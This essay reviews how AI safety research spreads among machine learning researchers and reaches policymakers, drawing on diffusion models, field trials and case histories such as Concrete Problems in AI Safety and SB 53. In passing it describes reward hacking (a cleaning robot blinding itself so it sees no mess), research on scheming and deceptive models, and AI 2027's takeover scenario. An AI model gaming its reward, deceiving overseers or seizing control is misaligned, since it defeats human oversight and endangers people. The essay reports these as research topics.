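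That reply is an opinion, but the trials of promotion support it somewhat, because publicity brought readers to randomly chosen papers. A company's name can attract journalists and officials who would never read a forum. It can also lead them to trust a result that nobody outside the company has checked.

In the same discussion, another user asked OpenAI to copy its blog posts to the forums, where the user would be more likely to see them, and an OpenAI employee agreed. Copying a post takes minutes, but DeepMind has sometimes also done the slower work of writing for different audiences. For one paper on reward hacking (when a model games the measure it is trained on), its researchers wrote a LessWrong post for people who work on safety full time and a separate blog post for machine learning researchers with only some interest in safety.

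## How have safety ideas reached machine learning researchers?

With its two posts on reward hacking, DeepMind tried to carry an idea from one community to another. The trials of promotion don't show whether this works, because they followed citations to single papers for a few years at most. An idea can keep spreading for much longer, as readers mention it to colleagues, teach it to students and take it with them to new jobs. Researchers call this diffusion.

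### Publication and word of mouth

Frank Bass set out one of the best-known models of diffusion in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Bass tested it on past sales of eleven consumer goods, and it predicted the size and timing of their peak sales well. If M people could adopt something and N have done so already, then

new adopters per year = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

Here p is the strength of outside influence, such as publication or advertising, and q is the strength of influence from earlier adopters, which grows as more people adopt. The last term, M − N, is the number of people who haven't yet adopted.

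Suppose 10,000 researchers could adopt a new safety test, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a year. At first nobody uses it, so publication alone brings in adopters, at a rate of 100 a year. Once 1,000 people have adopted it, the rate is (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.1) × 9,000 = 450 a year, and 360 of those come from the influence of earlier adopters. The rate peaks at about 1,050 a year when nearly half have adopted it, then falls because fewer people are left to adopt it.

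If q is larger than p, the peak comes after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. The table shows how stronger influence from outside or from colleagues changes the timing.

| p | q | 10% have adopted | Peak | 90% have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.2 years | 9.0 years | 14.4 years |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 2.9 years | 7.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 3.4 years | 6.7 years | 10.3 years |

These values are illustrative, not estimates for AI safety. For consumer products, p is typically 0.01 to 0.03 and q is 0.3 to 0.5. Huang (2026) notes in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* that machine learning techniques can spread much faster, since preprints let ideas travel within months.

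In this example, doubling outside influence does most to speed up the first 10% of adoption, while raising q by half does more to speed up the rest. Publicity is therefore most useful for a new idea. Once an idea has a few hundred users, its author may gain more by helping those users spread it, for example by sharing code that a colleague can run in an afternoon.

The model is simplified. It assumes that everyone is equally connected and equally easy to persuade, and that nobody gives up an idea they have adopted. It also assumes that each additional adopter adds the same influence, so hearing about an idea from two colleagues has twice the effect of hearing about it from one.

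### When one contact isn't enough

People can pick up news from a single contact. A new practice takes effort and may look odd at first, so people may want to see several others adopt it before they try it. If so, a tightly knit group could spread a practice better than a loose network with long-distance links, even though news would cross the loose network faster.

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested this with 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Centola randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of network, in which each person had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In the clustered networks, a person's buddies tended to be buddies with each other. In the random networks they mostly weren't, so a message could reach distant people in fewer steps. Whenever someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies got an email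 inviting them to join, and participants had no other way to hear about the forum.

On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to register after two buddies had joined than after one, and a third added a smaller boost. However, each buddy who joined triggered another email, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a second person's example from that of a second reminder.

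A researcher deciding whether to spend a year on safety probably needs more encouragement than Centola's participants, who only had to register for a website. If that's right, an author who wants people to adopt a safety practice might do better to give a talk to one whole team than to email one member of each of ten teams. Emailing ten teams is still the better way to make people aware of the practice.

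### Ideas that arrive with a new colleague

People also bring ideas with them when they change jobs. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, studied how five topics spread among the 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates. They searched the titles of 200,476 publications by 2,583 professors and found 241 cases where a department took up one of the topics for the first time. A newly hired professor had brought the topic in 88 of these cases (37%), and a professor already in the department had started working on it in the rest.

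The 37% overstates the effect of hiring, because a new professor is sometimes the first to publish on a topic by coincidence. To estimate how often this happens, Morgan and colleagues shuffled the titles among the papers and counted again.

| Topic | Adopted through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design (rules for auctions and markets) | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation (updating results without starting over) | 39% | 20% |
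| Topic modeling (sorting documents by theme) | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

For the first four topics, hiring accounts for 10 to 27 percentage points more than chance would. For deep learning there is no clear effect, perhaps because the topic became so popular that existing professors took it up without waiting for a new colleague to bring it. These estimates could be too low or too high. Searching titles misses some relevant papers, and the team credited new professors with bringing a topic if their first paper on it appeared up to two years after they arrived, though some may have picked it up in the new job.

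In 81% of the cases of adoption through hiring, the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. Eighteen of the departments had trained half of all the professors. In simulations where ideas passed between departments linked by hiring, ideas from prestigious universities spread further than equally good ideas from elsewhere, and starting at a prestigious university helped weak ideas most. Because these simulations assume that hiring spreads ideas, they show only what its effects could be.

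AI safety may have spread like mechanism design while it was a small specialty, and more like deep learning since it became popular. The study covers only universities, but many safety researchers work at companies. Even so, a supervisor whose student joins an AI company may influence practice there more than a paper would. This is also the best argument for free courses on AI safety, if enough of their students take such jobs.

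### How fast safety research has grown

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted safety papers at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They found 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number of safety papers rose 38-fold but their share only 13-fold, because the total number of accepted papers nearly tripled.

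Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. First, a model sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, putting doubtful cases in safety or ethics to avoid losing them. Then a model with more detailed instructions rejected papers for which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 of the 3,172 candidates.

To check the results, they repeated both stages on samples with a model from a different developer. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first stage and 85% in the second. Most candidates passed the second stage, so the models would often have agreed there by chance. One author then read the papers on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original model in 29 of the 34 second-stage cases.

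The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Silva and Oduro counted research on highly capable systems and their misuse, misalignment or loss of control. Their rules class a paper on protecting an image classifier from doctored pictures as reliability research and one on protecting a chatbot from malicious prompts as safety research. Some of the growth therefore comes from researchers who switched to language models and kept working on much the same problem. The LessWrong post that counted safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences also found a steep rise.

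The timing suggests that an outside event contributed to the growth, as well as word of mouth. Safety's share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Silva and Oduro link the growth in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment training and safeguards to the deployment of chat models. In Bass's terms, ChatGPT may have raised M (the number of potential adopters) more than p (outside influence) or q (word of mouth), because it gave many more researchers a reason to work on the safety of language models. A growth curve alone can't separate these effects.

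Practical topics have grown most. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 papers. Only 28 papers are mainly about control, deceptive models, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, but the count excludes the workshops, preprints and company reports where much of that work appears. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Silva and Oduro say it has almost disappeared, but their percentages imply about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. Its share fell because researchers new to the field chose other topics.

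### Where ideas fail to cross

Safety research has spread into machine learning conferences but remains largely separate from AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentions Black communities. Several papers have found that toxic-language filters or alignment training harm speakers of African American English. These are flaws in safety measures, but the papers describe them as ethical problems, so safety researchers may never come across this work.

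Silva and Oduro used rules that put most research on social bias under ethics, which created part of this divide. They therefore also checked the wording of the 254 papers focused on race, regardless of class. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measured the divide between safety and ethics research through co-authorship, using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The study's figures for each field imply that this share would have been about 51% if authors had chosen collaborators regardless of field.

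However, the two fields are still connected. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The actual share is about four fifths of what chance would produce, which suggests that ideas have further to travel between the fields but can still get across.

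A few people provide most of these connections, and *Mind the Gap!* concludes that the exchange depends on them. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, are on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and the top 5% are on 88%. But when the labels were random, the same groups were still on 53% and 86% of the paths, because people with many co-authors connect almost any two groups. These authors link the fields mostly because they collaborate so much, and only slightly because they are unusually interested in both.

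*Mind the Gap!* also defines safety broadly. Silva and Oduro found that only 27% of its safety papers count as safety under their own definition. Most of the others were about reliability or general machine learning. The co-authorship network may therefore partly reflect a gap between ethics and technical machine learning as a whole. It also does not measure who reads whose papers.

Centola's results suggest that one shared co-author may be enough to pass on news of an idea but not to get a whole group to adopt a practice. *Mind the Gap!* recommends joint conference tracks and workshops with reviewers from both fields. This is still a proposal, but it is more promising than relying on a few busy people because it could create many connections at once.

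### One paper's route into practice

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known attempt to bring safety ideas into mainstream machine learning. The paper described five problems that researchers could start working on immediately, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases (side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away someone's phone because it can't ask about every item (scalable oversight), or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration). It might also take habits that were safe in an office into a factory (distributional shift).

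Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came from outside machine learning, had already warned about machines far more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) deliberately took a different approach, arguing that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions" and proposing experiments for each problem. Amodei, a co-author, called Bostrom and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking in an interview but said that researchers should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems that existed (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016). Announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah wrote that safety concerns had to be grounded in real machine learning research (*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, 2016).

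Other researchers soon turned the problems into tests. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that some were already in Gym, the company's toolkit for comparing learning algorithms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented small game-like environments for testing side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift, among other problems. The two algorithms it tested learned to collect the visible reward but failed where that reward didn't match what the designer wanted. In 2021, two of the original authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, helped write a new roadmap, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which grouped the field's problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems around a model.

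The paper gave the field a shared vocabulary. *Mind the Gap!* chose its safety keywords partly from surveys organised around the same five problems. But researchers can use the vocabulary without changing what they do, so it's more informative to look at how one of the problems has been handled in practice.

Scalable oversight spread furthest. A person can judge whether a system is behaving well, but asking that person about every action costs too much. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested a solution. People compared pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, a second model learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the agent then trained on those predictions. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. OpenAI later used the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models follow instructions,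 and then to train ChatGPT. Huang lists both it and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, among the few contributions that reshaped AI research.

Publication explains only part of this. Amodei said in Conn's interview that research on the problems already existed but was scattered across unconnected parts of the literature. Other researchers had trained agents on human feedback before 2016. *Concrete Problems* brought such work together and explained why it mattered, but training on human feedback might well have developed without it.

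The idea also spread through the people who wrote the paper, so OpenAI didn't need to learn about it from a publication. Schulman already worked there when the paper came out, Amodei moved there from Google within weeks, and Christiano, then at Berkeley, joined as well. Schulman and Christiano also co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions.

Funding is harder to separate from hiring. The authors' jobs at Google, OpenAI and two universities let them work on oversight years before it was part of a popular product. Silva and Oduro attribute the wider rise of AI safety partly to "monetary influence", but they counted papers, not grants, so they can't tell from their data how much money mattered.

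Commercial need probably determined how widely the method spread. Amodei had made the commercial argument from the start. Discussing a robot that asks about every object, he said that "no one would sell any robots to do that". Training on human feedback made chatbots much more useful, so companies had a reason to adopt it whatever they thought about the risks of AI. The paper's other problems offer a rough comparison, because they had the same authors and received the same publicity on the same day. One of them, safe exploration, has a large research literature, but *AI Safety for Everyone* found that most studies of safe reinforcement learning tested their methods only in simulations. The comparison is imperfect because some of the problems may be harder to solve.

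A paper can easily get credit for growth it did not cause. *AI Safety for Everyone* reports that safety publications have grown since 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* appeared, but it attributes part of the growth to the spread of deep learning. A similar problem affects Huang's study of 36,113 submissions to the ICLR conference, which labels a paper a "topic initiator" if its topic's average share of the conference over the next three years is at least double the average for the two years before. Every paper on that topic from the same year meets this test, whether or not anyone read it.

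Huang also found almost no correlation between reviewers' scores and how far a paper redirected later research. That fits the history of *Concrete Problems*, which was influential as a preprint. However, Huang could not match many submissions to citation records, mostly rejected papers that never appeared on arXiv. The rejected papers left in the data are probably better than the average rejected paper, which would make reviewers look less accurate than they are.

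### What machine learning researchers like to read

A small pilot supports the approach Amodei and colleagues took. About 28 randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences were asked to go through eight short introductions to AI safety, some of them talks. They rated each on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

Technical pieces by machine learning researchers did best. Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI", on how AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow, came first on all three measures. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the risk that AI systems will seek power came last, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard was second to last overall. Participants said they disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on extinction or fear. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see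 empirical evidence.

The pattern has exceptions. A talk by Christiano, a machine learning researcher, ranked in the lower half for how much participants liked it, while a talk about interviews with researchers came near the top. The eight pieces differed in subject, length and format as well as in author and style. With so few pieces, nobody can tell which differences the participants were responding to.

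The sample was also small. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each average would be uncertain by about 0.6 points either way, so only large differences between pieces would be meaningful. In addition, all participants were told to go through the pieces in the same order. People may judge a talk on catastrophe differently if they have already read a careful technical essay. Randomizing the order would have easily fixed this problem.

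The pilot's main limitation is that it measured liking, agreement and learning but not changes in anyone's work. Researchers may enjoy an essay without changing what they work on, and may still be thinking a year later about one they disliked. *AI Safety for Everyone* argues that a focus on existential risk may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, which is plausible given the participants' complaints. But while public warnings about extinction from prominent scientists in 2023 may have put some people off, safety's share of conference papers grew fastest just after that year.

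A reader of the pilot's results pointed out that the most popular pieces contained less about existential risk than the least popular ones. Introductions that focus less on it might therefore bring in more people who then work on problems with little bearing on the worst outcomes. The conference record includes 1,581 papers on interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training and 14 on scheming and deception. Gentler introductions could have contributed to this gap, but scheming may also be harder to study, or the people who study it may mostly publish elsewhere.

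## What makes policymakers act on research?

Officials can read good research, believe it and still do nothing, because they usually need money, staff and other people's agreement before they can adopt a policy. An engineer, by contrast, can often start using a new safety test the same week. Counts of policy citations don't show whether officials didn't read the research, didn't believe it or believed it but didn't act. Several teams have therefore run randomised trials of ways to get research to officials. Most of these trials are about taxes, health or children's services, but one is about AI.

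### What officials will give up to see a study

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The first tested whether officials want research and believe it. At conferences in 2017 and 2018, the researchers asked 764 officials, about half of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would improve thinking skills in their own town. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give up some of them to learn the result of a randomised trial of such a programme.

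The officials named the most tickets they would pay to see a result, and the tablet then drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than their limit, they paid it and saw the result. The limit determined whether they bought the result but not what they paid, so they had no reason to misstate it. The price was usually zero, so at least 80% of officials saw a result whatever they had offered. The team could therefore study how officials reacted to research even if they weren't keen to buy it.

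On average, officials offered tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates about 30% of the way towards it, though about a quarter of the officials didn't change theirs at all. They responded about as strongly to bad news as to good news, and didn't favour results that fitted their existing views.

The officials also gave more weight to larger studies, but not as much as they should have. Suppose a reader gives a study weight w and their earlier belief weight 1 − w. If studies differ only in size, the ratio w/(1 − w) should be proportional to the sample size. A study from Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. The larger of two American studies had 37.9 times as many participants as the smaller, but the ratio was only 5.4 times as high. Officials cared no more about studies from countries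 closer to Brazil's income level than about American ones.

The $36 came from a prize that officials had received minutes earlier, so it doesn't show that they would spend public money on research. The experiment also measured officials' beliefs only minutes after they saw the evidence.

### From a briefing to a policy

The second experiment followed officials for much longer. In late 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor presented trials showing that more people pay their taxes on time when they get reminder letters from the government. Mayors who came also saw a sample letter and took home a short brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they were sending reminders.

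In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities were using the policy. Attending the session raised adoption by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, but only 37.9% of invited mayors attended, along with less than 1% of those not invited. The invitation itself must therefore have raised adoption by about four points (0.37 × 10.3), or one extra municipality for every 26 mayors invited. This lower figure is more useful for planning a similar event, because organisers can't make the officials they invite attend.

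The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Tax officials' answers gave almost the same estimate as the mayors', which makes it less likely that the mayors were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. The tax officials' beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate, although it was the mayors who had attended, so the information seems to have spread within the municipality.

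It's less clear that the findings themselves persuaded anyone. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation to send letters might have worked as well. The session may also have reminded mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem. But a general interest in the problem might also have led them to adopt financial incentives for paying on time, and the session didn't have that effect.

### Why cities ignored their own trials

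Cities that run a trial themselves should find it easier to act on the result. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) checked this for 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments test small changes in how they communicate. In one typical trial, the city sent a simpler letter to some people with overdue traffic fines. City staff had helped design each trial, and lawyers and managers had already approved the new wording.

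Even so, the cities kept using the new version after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%). The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the versions with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those with no benefit or a harmful effect. Adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest, but that difference could be due to chance.

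Whether the city had already been sending a letter or email of that kind mattered most. If it had, it adopted the new version in 14 of 21 trials (67%). If the trial had introduced a new message, the city kept it in six of 52 (12%). Researchers and government staff who tried to predict the results expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues think the explanation is inertia. A department that sends a letter every year has a budget, a schedule and a person responsible for it, so changing the wording is easy. A new letter needs all of these, and after the trial nobody has the job of sending it again. The cities that dropped new messages sent nothing in their place. The gap was about as large for emails as for paper letters, so postage costs don't explain it. It also appeared between trials within the same city, which suggests that it isn't only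 because some cities are better run.

Nobody randomly assigned which trials would use an existing letter, so another difference between the projects could still explain the result. But evidence seemed to matter more where a routine already existed. In those 21 trials, cities adopted nine of the 10 versions with a significant benefit and five of the other 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest officials use evidence to choose between versions of something they are going to do anyway.

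DellaVigna and colleagues then asked city officials what would help them adopt successful changes. Of seven options, the officials rated priority from senior decision-makers as the most helpful, and stronger evidence and reminders as the least. One said that if a manager doesn't expect evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list".

### Matching researchers with congressional offices

Legislators' offices have fewer routines of this kind, but their staff regularly need help with whatever bill they are writing. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a programme built around those needs in a trial of 96 US congressional offices that worked on policy for children and families. Programme staff asked the treatment offices what they were working on, matched them with trained researchers who knew the subject, and arranged meetings. The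 control offices got publicly available research materials.

Over the first six months, 23% more of the matched offices than of the control offices introduced a bill containing research language. A bill counted if it used existing findings or called for a new study. Most bills in Congress never become law, and the trial didn't measure whether these did, or whether the research had changed what they would do.

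Staff in the matched offices also rated research 7% more useful for understanding issues, but no more useful for directly shaping policy or defending a position. Crowley and colleagues tested three kinds of use and found an effect on only one, with a p-value of 0.04, so that result may well be luck. If the programme affected none of them, three independent tests would still have about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result.

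The programme may have helped the researchers as much as the policymakers. Researchers in the programme kept up their contact with policymakers during the trial, while contact declined in the control group. A later evaluation in Texas, *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, found that researchers felt they knew more about contacting legislative offices after similar training, but it didn't test whether legislators acted differently.

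### Emails to legislators

Matching takes a lot of staff time, whereas sending an email takes almost none. In the trial on AI policy, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers and a leading AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices got a story, some got expert information and the rest got only background on the think tank. The stories covered topics such as growing competition between the United States and China and the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, according to the researchers' account in The Living Library.

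Compared with the background email, emails with expert information increased engagement by 28% and emails with stories increased it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. These are relative increases, so if 5% of offices engaged with the background email, between 6% and 7% would have engaged with the other emails. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition, and offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more.

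*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. A safety group that judged its emails by clicks alone could miss an effect like this, because a legislator who clicks on a story doesn't necessarily support the policy.

*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports another trial, in which researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators about child abuse and mental health. Legislators opened 22.8% of the first emails that had state figures on both the problem and its cost, 14.8% of those that had state figures only on the problem, and 18.5% of those that had national figures. But including state figures on both didn't lead more legislators to open the policy brief or ask to talk to a researcher.

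Even the difference in opening rates is doubtful. Every legislator in a state got the same version, so the trial in effect compared three groups of states, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Purtle and colleagues accounted for this. They also expected state figures to do better than national ones, but found the opposite. The fuller emails seemed to attract only Democrats.

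Contacting policymakers repeatedly may help. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) sent state legislators on health committees up to 75 emails over about a year, with short fact sheets written by researchers. The legislators posted 24% more social media messages about COVID-19 that used research language. This was 789 extra posts from about 3,000 legislators, or perhaps one for every 290 emails, not counting emails to their staff. Scott and colleagues identified research language by searching for phrases such as "data shows" and didn't check whether the posts were accurate.

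### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

Lobbyists also give legislators research, usually in support of a particular bill. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed 22 legislators on bills in person. The other three used one-page research summaries or emails about funding for colleges and students. None of the four increased the share of legislators who publicly supported the proposals.

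In the veterans experiment, a member of the legislature's staff also gave the same information to other legislators. These legislators supported 26.7% of the bills, compared with 16.3% in the control group. But by chance, the staffer had briefed them more often on two bills that were already popular. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated an increase of 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1.

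They nevertheless conclude that the staffer was influential and the lobbyist was not. The adjusted estimates differ by about five points, and the standard error of that difference is nearly four if we treat them as independent, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that the messenger mattered. The case for staff briefings depends more on an earlier trial in the same legislature, in which the same staffer's briefings raised support by about five points. Adam Zelizer, who ran that trial, described the effect in the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise* as one extra supporter for every 20 legislators briefed. He also estimated that a briefing influenced the briefed legislator's colleagues about 60% as much as it influenced the legislator.

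Camp and colleagues summarise two other trials. In one, phone calls from an interest group's staff didn't win legislators' votes, though calls from constituents may have. In the other, lobbyists increased public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when they took a legislator's aide to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol.

### How far each route got

The trials measured different points on the way from an unread email to a new policy.

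| Route | What the trial measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Email with state figures and costs (Purtle and colleagues) | Opening the email | 4 to 8 points, but doubtful |
| The same email | Opening the policy brief | None found |
| Email about AI with a story or expert information (*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*) | Clicking a link or joining a webinar | 28% to 34% more |
| One study result on a tablet (Hjort and colleagues) | Belief | About 30% of the way to the study's result |
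| Up to 75 emails (Scott and colleagues) | Research language in social media posts | 24% more |
| Lobbyists' briefings and emails (Camp and colleagues) | Public support for a proposal | None found |
| Matching with researchers (Crowley and colleagues) | Research language in bills | 23% more offices |
| Invitation to a 45-minute session (Hjort and colleagues) | Adopted policy | About 4 points |

The table can't be used to rank the routes, because no two of these trials measured the same outcome on the same subject. Only the Brazilian session led to a measured change in policy, and Hjort and colleagues had chosen that policy because it was easy to adopt. The same session on a policy that was harder to adopt might have changed only beliefs.

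### From reminder letters to AI rules

A Brazilian mayor can introduce reminder letters without asking a legislature. The letters are cheap, randomised trials had shown that they work, and they bring in money that the mayor can spend. A law requiring AI companies to test their models before release needs many votes and imposes costs on the companies. Experts disagree about how much good it would do, and its main benefit would be a disaster that doesn't happen. Inviting policymakers to a briefing on such a law would probably raise its chance of passing by much less than four points.

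AI safety organisations also have far fewer governments to persuade, because only a handful can effectively regulate the largest AI companies. The Brazilian team invited 881 mayors, which probably led about 34 more municipalities to adopt the policy, and it didn't matter which ones. A safety organisation can't rely on a small average effect across hundreds of governments. It makes more sense to put substantial resources into persuading each government, as the congressional programme did with its offices, and to concentrate on the people who control the relevant decision.

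Some safety proposals would only modify something a government already does. A body that already tests AI models could adopt a better test, and a department that already buys AI systems could add a question to its purchasing form. If these bodies behave like American cities, they will adopt such changes far more readily than proposals that need a new office and budget. Researchers therefore have reason to find out what officials are already working on before choosing how to present a result, and sometimes before choosing what to study. But if they proposed only what fits existing routines, they would leave out some of the most important ideas, including any that need a new regulator.

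Nobody can run a randomised trial of a law against AI catastrophes, but weak evidence may be less of an obstacle than researchers expect. Officials in Brazil gave too little weight to sample size, and American cities adopted letters at similar rates whether or not the letters had been proven to work. So another study that somewhat strengthens the case for a rule may do little to get it adopted. A safety group might achieve more by helping an office draft the rule or by persuading a senior official to make it a priority.

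Opponents of a rule can use the same methods, often with more money. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* reports a field experiment in which a political organisation tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its local members who had donated to campaigns. The experiment found that donations make it easier to see officials, which favours companies and wealthy donors over most researchers. Popular support may not make up for this, since Kalla's *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018) found that most state legislators aren't interested in learning what the public thinks.

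The experiments in which lobbying failed are only slightly reassuring. They tested whether information persuades ordinary legislators after bills are largely written. Three of the four excluded some or all legislative leaders, in two cases because the lobbyist couldn't risk not contacting them. A company that wants to stop a safety bill may need to persuade only one of those leaders not to schedule a vote.

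## How have AI safety arguments reached governments?

Nobody can run a randomised trial of a law on AI risk, so we have to rely on case histories, in which researchers' arguments were only one of many things officials heard. Four publications are worth comparing because they were released so differently: a one-sentence statement, a report that governments commissioned, a free online forecast and a book sold in shops. An official can notice a publication without agreeing with it, or agree without voting for anything, so it helps to consider attention, stated agreement and changes in law separately.

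### A sentence that leaders could quote

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It was free to read online, and newspapers around the world reported it.

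Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said within days that the government was looking at the issue "very carefully". On June 7 he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament that September. Sunak quoted it in October, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

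These leaders clearly noticed the statement and said they took the risk seriously, but it's much less clear that the statement caused the summit. When the statement appeared, ChatGPT had been out for six months, Sunak's government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, and he had met the heads of the three companies six days earlier. The signatures probably made the idea safer to repeat, because a politician could quote the statement without defending the argument for it.

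So many people could sign the statement partly because it proposed no law. The agreement didn't last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US government later opposed states' attempts to regulate advanced AI, while international meetings turned from safety to investment and adoption.

### A report that governments asked for

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content. The report came out on February 3, in time for a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

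Most researchers have to find their own readers in government, but Bengio's report has a contact in each country that nominated one. Australia's was a research director at the national science agency, and the country's industry department describes the report on its website. The department notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore support the same document, but an official drafting a law has to look elsewhere for proposals.

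In California, AI safety arguments reached the government through a report by a group of academics. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for their advice after vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models assess their risks and adopt safeguards. The academics' report, published in June 2025, sorted the risks into the same three groups as the first International AI Safety Report (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks). In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor's office said the law built on the group's recommendations.

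This is the best case of the four for research contributing to a law, although the research passed through a second report first. The advice was one reason SB 53 succeeded, and another was that the bill required less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Some of the same people were also involved at several stages. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how California is putting SB 53 into practice. Among Ziosi's 12 co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had co-led Newsom's group, and Stephen Clare was a lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Officials may have learned as much from talking to such people as from reading their work.

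### A free forecast and a paid book

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors posted *AI 2027* on a free website. *AI 2027* tells a story, month by month, in which AI systems take over AI research. In one ending the systems kill nearly everyone, and in the other a slowdown keeps them under the control of a small group of people. Kokotajlo and his co-authors promoted it through podcasts and newspaper interviews.

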